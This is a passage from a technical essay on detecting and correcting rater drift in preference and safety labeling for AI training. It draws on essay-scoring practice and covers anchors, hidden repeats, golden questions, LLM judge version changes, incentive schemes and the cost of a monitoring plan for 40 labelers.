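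Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher. The average shift was only 0.11, so a team that checked only the average would have concluded that little had changed. Gemma 4 was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so adjusting its scores to match Gemma 3's would lose that improvement. In such cases, Zhang and Yang recommend either rescoring old work with the new version or continuing to use the old one.

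Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, an extreme form of centrality. It wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. Adjusting the scores cannot recover differences they do not contain, and Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge. The same version did distinguish good work from bad in code review, which shows why anchors should come from the kind of work the judge will score.

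The update to Mistral also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, though rescoring with an unchanged version would have replaced about 45% of them anyway.

Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 calls that checks for all three problems, using at least 24 anchors that cover different levels of quality. Their cutoffs are provisional, and which anchors are used can matter as much as how many. The switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made scores stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the wider set of proposals.

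### Placing models on a scale built by people

Anchors can also show how a whole group of models differs from people. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models answer the ten survey questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, then used anchored estimation to place them on the human scale:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_human − δ_human − ρ_model − τ_k

They fixed each comment's hatefulness (θ) and each question's difficulty (δ) at the values estimated from human ratings, so the fit estimated only the models' severities (ρ) and the thresholds (τ). As before, a rater with *low* severity labels comments as hateful more readily.

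For example, suppose people's ratings imply that a rater of severity 0 would call a certain kind of comment hateful 66% of the time, a log-odds of 0.66. If a model does so 78% of the time, a log-odds of 1.27, its severity is 0.66 − 1.27, or about −0.6.

All nine models had lower severities than the median person, from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Based on severity alone, GPT-5.4 would call the same kind of comment hateful 70% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B would do so 87% of the time. Fitting only the models' ratings, with their average severity set to zero, would have hidden this shared tendency.

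In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to rate more severely, but the correlation was only 0.52. Capability therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in severity and is a poor guide to how any particular update will change it. Reversing the order of the questions also raised GPT-OSS 120B's severity by 0.61 logits, without any change of version.

A single severity estimate for each model also hides some large differences between questions. The models called comments hate speech more readily than expected, but they were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of the human raters saw a call for genocide, compared with one of the nine models. A team that repeats anchored estimation after each update should therefore also check each question separately.

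### A frozen model as a check on human raters

A model that never changes could help detect drift in human raters. ETS tried something similar on GRE essays with e-rater, scoring software that relies on features such as grammar, organization and word length. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) compared e-rater's scores with human scores on essays from 2006–2007 and on about 356,000 essays from 2008–2009. The average human score was roughly equal to e-rater's in the first period and 0.20 standard deviations lower in the second. Exact agreement between the two fell by only one or two percentage points.

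Raters then rescored 3,000 of the older essays without seeing the original scores. Their new scores averaged about 0.23 lower, which confirmed that the human standard had become harsher. (The drift took about two years. The update to Sonnet 4.6 lowered ENEM scores by 0.74 standard deviations at once.)

The rescoring was necessary because the gap alone can't identify the cause:

gap in period t = s_t + b_t

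Here s_t is how much harsher the raters have become, and b_t is how far the software's scores would exceed human scores on that period's work if the raters still used their original standard. b_t can change even if the software is frozen, because the work can change. For instance, Trapani and colleagues found that average word length had changed between the two periods. With hundreds of thousands of essays, random error is negligible and b_t is the main source of doubt.

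This doubt is greater when raters judge a chatbot that developers keep retraining, because the frozen model may overrate the chatbot's new style. A frozen model is therefore best used as an inexpensive early warning that people should rescore old items. It should be a model the project can store, since a hosted one may become unavailable. Any later replacement also needs checking, and *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposes methods for monitoring both human and automated scoring.

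### When raters see a model's suggestions

A model can't be an independent check if it influences the raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others worked without help.

Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. In most conditions they were more confident in their answers. They often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose. This shows that the assisted labels were no longer an independent standard for evaluating the models. It doesn't show whether the labels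 were better or worse, because the task was subjective.

Suppose raters adopt a model's score on 40% of items and use their own judgment on the rest. If an update makes the model 100 points harsher, their average score will fall by 40 points, even though their own standards haven't changed. If the model stays fixed and the raters become 50 points harsher, their average score will fall by only 30 points. AI help can therefore pass a model's drift on to every rater at once and hide some of the raters' own drift.

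Experts should set the scores for anchors and validity papers without seeing suggestions. A project can also hide the suggestions on a random tenth of each rater's ordinary items. The difference between assisted and unassisted labels measures the immediate effect of the suggestions, while anchors among the unassisted items can show whether the rater's own standard is changing. The workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 35 minutes on the task, so it can't show whether months of suggestions would change how people judge when working alone. Testing that would require a comparison group of raters who never see suggestions.

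## Which testing practices carry over to AI feedback

Most of the checks that testing programs run on essay scorers can also work for AI feedback, but preference labels and safety labels don't meet the same conditions. Textbook advice is brief. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against annotator drift but doesn't describe either. The table lists the conditions each testing practice requires.

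| Practice | Condition it relies on | Preference labels | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | The item and the standard stay the same, and raters treat the item as new work | Mostly met, though old responses come to look dated | Met until the policy changes |
| Seeded items with a key | Experts agree on the answer, and raters can't spot the item | Met only for pairs with a clear winner | Met for clear cases, if experts keep the key up to date |
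| Hidden repeats | Raters have forgotten their first answer | Met, but close pairs give noisy results | Met |
| Overlap | Raters judge the same item independently | Met | Met |
| Severity models | Ratings are absolute, and shared items link the raters | Not needed, because severity cancels | Met if raters share items |
| Live feedback | A supervisor knows the right answer | Met only for clear pairs | Met where the written rule settles the case |
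| Rescoring | Someone still applies the right standard | Partly met, since a second opinion may be no better than the first | Met if experts or retrained raters do it |
| Limits on shift length | The employer controls working hours | Often not met | Often not met |

### Changing rules and missing answer keys

ETS's *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) advises retraining test scorers on fresh prescored responses at the start of each session. This works because the rubric stays the same throughout a project, so a 4 means the same thing in every session. A safety policy can change in the middle of a project, so a labeling team has to update the answer keys for the affected examples before retraining its labelers.

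Many preference labels have no answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many of a labeler's choices an expert would have to check to tell a careful labeler from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 choices, even on the optimistic assumption that the expert knows what share of people would prefer each response. Far fewer checks were enough on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner.

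Liu and colleagues therefore favor hidden repeats. In their model, a labeler pays attention to a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The two labels for a repeated pair then match with probability

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that an attentive labeler has no stable preference and in effect guesses the second time. If δ is 0.1, about 50 repeats can distinguish a labeler who attends to 80% of pairs from one who attends to all of them. But in the small study of repeated AI comparisons mentioned earlier, people made the same choice only 68% of the time. If they were all paying attention, δ was 0.64, and the same test would take over 1,000 repeats. Repeats are therefore a good way to monitor a whole pool, but a poor way to judge one person on close pairs.

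Repeats also can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person's ratings will be very consistent but will measure the wrong thing.

Live feedback has a similar limit. A supervisor can tell a labeler that she missed a rule about medical advice, but if the supervisor corrects her choice between two equally accurate answers, the labeler mainly learns the supervisor's taste, as does everyone else who gets the same feedback.

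### Pooled labels and individual scores

If an essay scorer becomes harsher, the students whose essays she scores lose marks, whatever her colleagues do. One preference labeler's drift matters much less, because developers pool thousands of labels to train a reward model.

Suppose 40 labelers do equal amounts of work, and each one's chance of choosing the longer response changes independently, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The pool's average will typically move by 10 / √40, or about 1.6 points. If all 40 labelers' chances shift by 10 points in the same direction, the average moves by 10 points.

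Averaging cancels less of the independent drift when a few people produce a large share of the labels. If five of the 40 labelers produce half of the labels, the typical movement from independent drift rises from 1.6 points to 2.4. Independent carelessness also makes labels noisier, but it doesn't push the reward model towards a particular kind of response.

Testing programs have good reason to spend heavily on monitoring individual scorers, but a labeling project should give priority to tracking drift across its whole pool of raters, which is also easier to measure.

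Baldwin and colleagues advise testing programs to reevaluate a response when one scorer passes it and another fails it. This practice was designed to protect individual students, but it is also useful for safety labels. A labeling team could send an item to an expert when two labelers disagree about whether it breaks a rule. However, the team should measure drift on a separate random sample, because choosing items by their old labels causes regression to the mean.

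### Improving responses and changing staff

Essays from 2012 look much like essays from 2016, but a chatbot's answers can change noticeably in months, so old answers used as anchors may stand out, as benchmark items did in OpenAI's 2019 project. A team can deal with this by adding anchors from newer versions of the chatbot and using the old and new sets together for a month to link them.

Giving labelers items in random order takes little effort. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that drift then affects every group of items alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than absolute rates. A developer comparing two chatbot versions should therefore have labelers judge both in the same weeks, in shuffled order, instead of comparing June's labels with January's.

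Labeling staff also seem to turn over quickly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The median respondent had been with their employer for one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three years. Respondents were recruited through social media and worker networks, so they may not represent the whole workforce.

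A project can lose all its labelers at once if its vendor closes. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that the labeling company Sama is winding down. A client that loses its vendor can't have its old and new labelers work side by side, but it can give the new ones the old anchor items if it has kept them with their original labels and instructions. Clients should store these themselves rather than rely on the vendor.

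Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. When labelers start out undertrained, a rise in accuracy over the first weeks may just mean that they are learning the job, so the team should train them properly before collecting the baseline labels.

Limits on shift length carry over least easily. According to Baldwin and colleagues, test scorers typically work no more than seven hours a day, with frequent breaks. Scale AI says that contributors to its labeling platform choose when and how much they work. A platform can close a session after two hours, but it can't stop someone from continuing on another platform. More than half of the workers in the 2025 survey had at least one other job. Their median paid week was 29 hours, but two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, so paid hours understate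 their screen time.

### Seeded items that labelers recognize

Labelers who recognize a test question with a known answer can take extra care over it. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers recognize these questions when a small pool of them is reused. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers can also cooperate to identify the questions by exploiting the pool's limited size.

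Keyed items have to look like ordinary work, and their answers have to be close to certain. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for such items by picking the preference pairs on which a reward model was most confident, and suggested that experts then review them. On most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

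They then tested these "golden questions" on 90 paid annotators and compared them with questions containing an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the golden questions right were more accurate on the rest of their work than those who missed one. The gap was smaller for the instructed questions, which are easy to spot and require little judgment.

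Golden questions catch carelessness better than they catch changes in taste. If one response is obviously better, a labeler who has come to like longer answers will still choose it. The reward model may also reflect the tastes of the people who labeled its training data, so the expert review is worth keeping. Ordinary attention checks can miss drift too. Mou and colleagues found that half of the image labelers whose performance was declining had passed them.

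A labeler could also do well on both keyed items and repeats by copying a chatbot's answers, and an anchor would then show drift in the chatbot instead of the labeler. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools.

### Paying for accuracy

Bonuses can encourage care, but they also give labelers a reason to look for the seeds. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a fixed bonus for passing enough of n checks with pay that rises with every check passed. Liu and colleagues calculate how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the fixed bonus and 1/n with the rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by a little over half with the fixed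 bonus and by three-quarters with the rising pay.

The fixed bonus does worse because a labeler who expects to pass comfortably can ease off until she is only slightly above the pass mark. This is a theoretical result from a model in which each labeler's effort is constant over time.

What a project pays for matters as much as the formula. Baldwin and colleagues warn against paying scorers for speed and against evaluating them in a way that rewards avoiding the ends of the scale. Many labeling projects already put workers under time pressure. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a time estimate for each task said it was often too short. If a project paid a bonus for consistency on repeats, a labeler could earn it in full by always choosing the longer response. It seems safest to base bonuses on keyed items with clear answers and to keep anchors and repeats out of pay.

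### A monitoring plan for 40 labelers

Suppose 40 people each work 25 hours a week for 26 weeks. At five minutes per judgment, each makes 300 judgments a week, of which 200 are preference labels and 100 are safety labels. The project produces 312,000 judgments in 26,000 hours. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the 2025 survey, the work costs $390,000.

The plan uses 30 of each labeler's 300 weekly judgments for monitoring. The table's last column gives the smallest shift across the whole pool that a comparison of two four-week periods would detect 80% of the time. It is calculated with the same kind of arithmetic as for validity papers.

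| Check | Per labeler each week | Whole pool in four weeks | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference anchors, four types | 10 | 400 of each type | 10 points in the preference rate |
| Hidden repeats | 5 | 800 | 6 points in self-consistency |
| Overlap on new pairs | 5 | 800 | 6 points in agreement |
| Keyed safety items, borderline | 5 | 800 | 7 points in the unsafe rate (0.28 logits) |
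| Keyed safety items, clear | 5 | 800 | 3 points in accuracy |

The anchors should cover changes that the team has reason to expect. One type could pair a long response with a short one, another a fluent response with a more accurate one, and a third a sympathetic response with a more direct one. A fourth type should pair two responses where one is clearly better, to catch carelessness.

At ten anchors a week, a bank of 260 pairs lasts the whole project without any labeler seeing the same pair twice, so nobody can repeat an answer from memory. Each labeler gets the pairs in a different random order, as Uto's essay scorers did, so the pool judges pairs from across the bank throughout the project. The safety items work the same way. Labelers could still compare notes, but finding an item in common wouldn't prove it was an anchor, because two people may also get the same ordinary item.

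Repeats should come at least four weeks after the first judgment, with the positions of the two responses swapped. Until the first repeats are due, their slots can be used for overlap items.

Having several labelers rate the same pairs helps interpret the other results. If their agreement falls on new pairs but stays steady on the anchor pairs, the new responses have probably become harder to tell apart. If it falls on both, the labelers have probably changed.

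The figures in the table are slightly optimistic because they assume an unchanged pool. If ten of the 40 people leave and personal preference rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the detectable shift on each type of anchor rises only from 9.9 to 10.2 points. The plan is much weaker at detecting drift in individual labelers. Five clear safety items a week would be enough to show within about five weeks that a labeler had dropped from 95% accuracy to 80%. But detecting a half-logit change in one person's safety threshold requires about 250 borderline items in each period, which would take 50 weeks to collect.

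An older rule of thumb sets the number of keyed questions at the square root of a worker's total labels. For 7,800 labels that is 88, or three to four a week. This may be enough to estimate a worker's accuracy once, but it is too few to track monthly changes.

Monitoring takes 2,600 hours of labeling, which costs $39,000. Three experts at $100 an hour would need 65 hours in total to set the key for the safety items, adding $6,500. The total is about 12% of the labeling budget, excluding vendor fees and the analyst's time. If all the labelers were specialists paid $100 an hour, the 2,600 hours would cost $260,000. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms offer specialists that rate or more.

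### What to do after an alarm

The plan has eight measures, counting the four types of anchor separately. Comparing five later months with a baseline month on each measure takes about 40 tests, so at the 5% level the team should expect two false alarms. Before changing anything, the team should give each labeler ten more anchors or safety items of the type whose results changed. The 400 extra judgments take about 33 hours and cost $500.

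If the shift remains, the next step is to check what else changed that week. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests looking for breaks in the labels around changes to the instructions, the model or the vendor's policies. A jump on the day a new safety rule took effect may only mean that the key and the baseline need updating.

Retraining makes sense when labelers have moved away from a written rule. The team should also relabel the affected safety items, starting with the borderline ones. Four weeks of work produce 14,400 new safety labels. If a tenth of them are borderline, relabeling those takes 120 hours and costs $1,800 at the ordinary wage. The relabelers must first show on keyed items that they have returned to the right standard.

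Down-weighting suits a single labeler who has become careless, but it can't correct a shift that all labelers share, because lowering every weight equally changes nothing. Removing inconsistent labelers can also change the pool's standard. In a dataset of harm ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that filtering out the least consistent labelers flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale.

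That link may partly be an artifact of the 15-point threshold for inconsistency. A labeler who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't produce a gap that large, but one who uses the whole scale easily can. A team that filtered on this measure might remove lenient labelers instead of careless ones, so it should check labelers on clear items before down-weighting anyone.

When the pool's taste has changed and no rule says which taste is right, the team can fit a time term:

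P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + w_t(z_A − z_B))

Here r is the reward, z is a feature such as length, and w_t is the extra weight that labelers give the feature in period t. The analyst sets w to zero in the baseline month. If the longer response in a typical anchor pair used to win 50% of the time and now wins 60%, w_t(z_A − z_B) is about 0.4. The analyst includes this term when fitting the reward model but leaves it out when training the chatbot, so that the chatbot learns from the labelers' baseline preferences.

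This requires the anchors, because w_t could otherwise rise just because newer long responses are better. The team also has to decide whether it wants to keep the baseline standard. If labelers have learned to notice padding or flattery, it would be better to keep the new standard and relabel some of the early work.

### Would the money be better spent on more labels?

Without monitoring, the same labelers could judge 312,000 new items instead of 280,800. The extra labels would reduce random error by about 5%, but they would not correct a shift that all the labelers share.

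For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 labels for estimating how often people prefer the longer of two responses. With monitoring, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. Spending the monitoring time on more labels would reduce it to 1.50. But if the whole rater pool shifts by 10 points halfway through the project, the average will be off by 5 points with either number of labels. In this example, the extra labels are worth more than monitoring only if drift would bias the average by less than about half a point.

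That comparison overstates the benefit of monitoring, because the team can only correct a shift it notices. A shift of 3 points halfway through would bias the average by 1.5 points, and the monthly checks would usually miss it. The case for monitoring depends on how likely a large shift is. If the plan catches a 10-point shift 80% of the time and the team can then correct most of it, the checks reduce the expected squared error as long as the chance of such a shift is above roughly 1.3%. For a question answered with only 100 labels, the chance would have to be above about 13%, because random error is larger. How often shifts of this size happen in paid preference labeling is unknown.

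Liu and colleagues raise a stronger version of the objection in *How Humans Help LLMs*. If a company can afford experts to check hundreds of labels from every labeler, it could hire those experts to do the labeling. Checking 100 to 500 labels a week from each of 40 labelers would take 4,000 to 20,000 expert judgments, while the labelers make only 12,000 judgments in total. This is a good argument against having experts review each person's work, but a much weaker one against a shared bank of keyed items, because 780 expert judgments are enough to set the answers for 10,400 checks.

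*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that even a small set of repeated items can provide useful information, although it is an open question how few are worth including. For a two-week project whose labels all come from one chatbot version, it would probably be enough to shuffle the items and keep a few dozen anchors for later. Most of the remaining money should go to labels.
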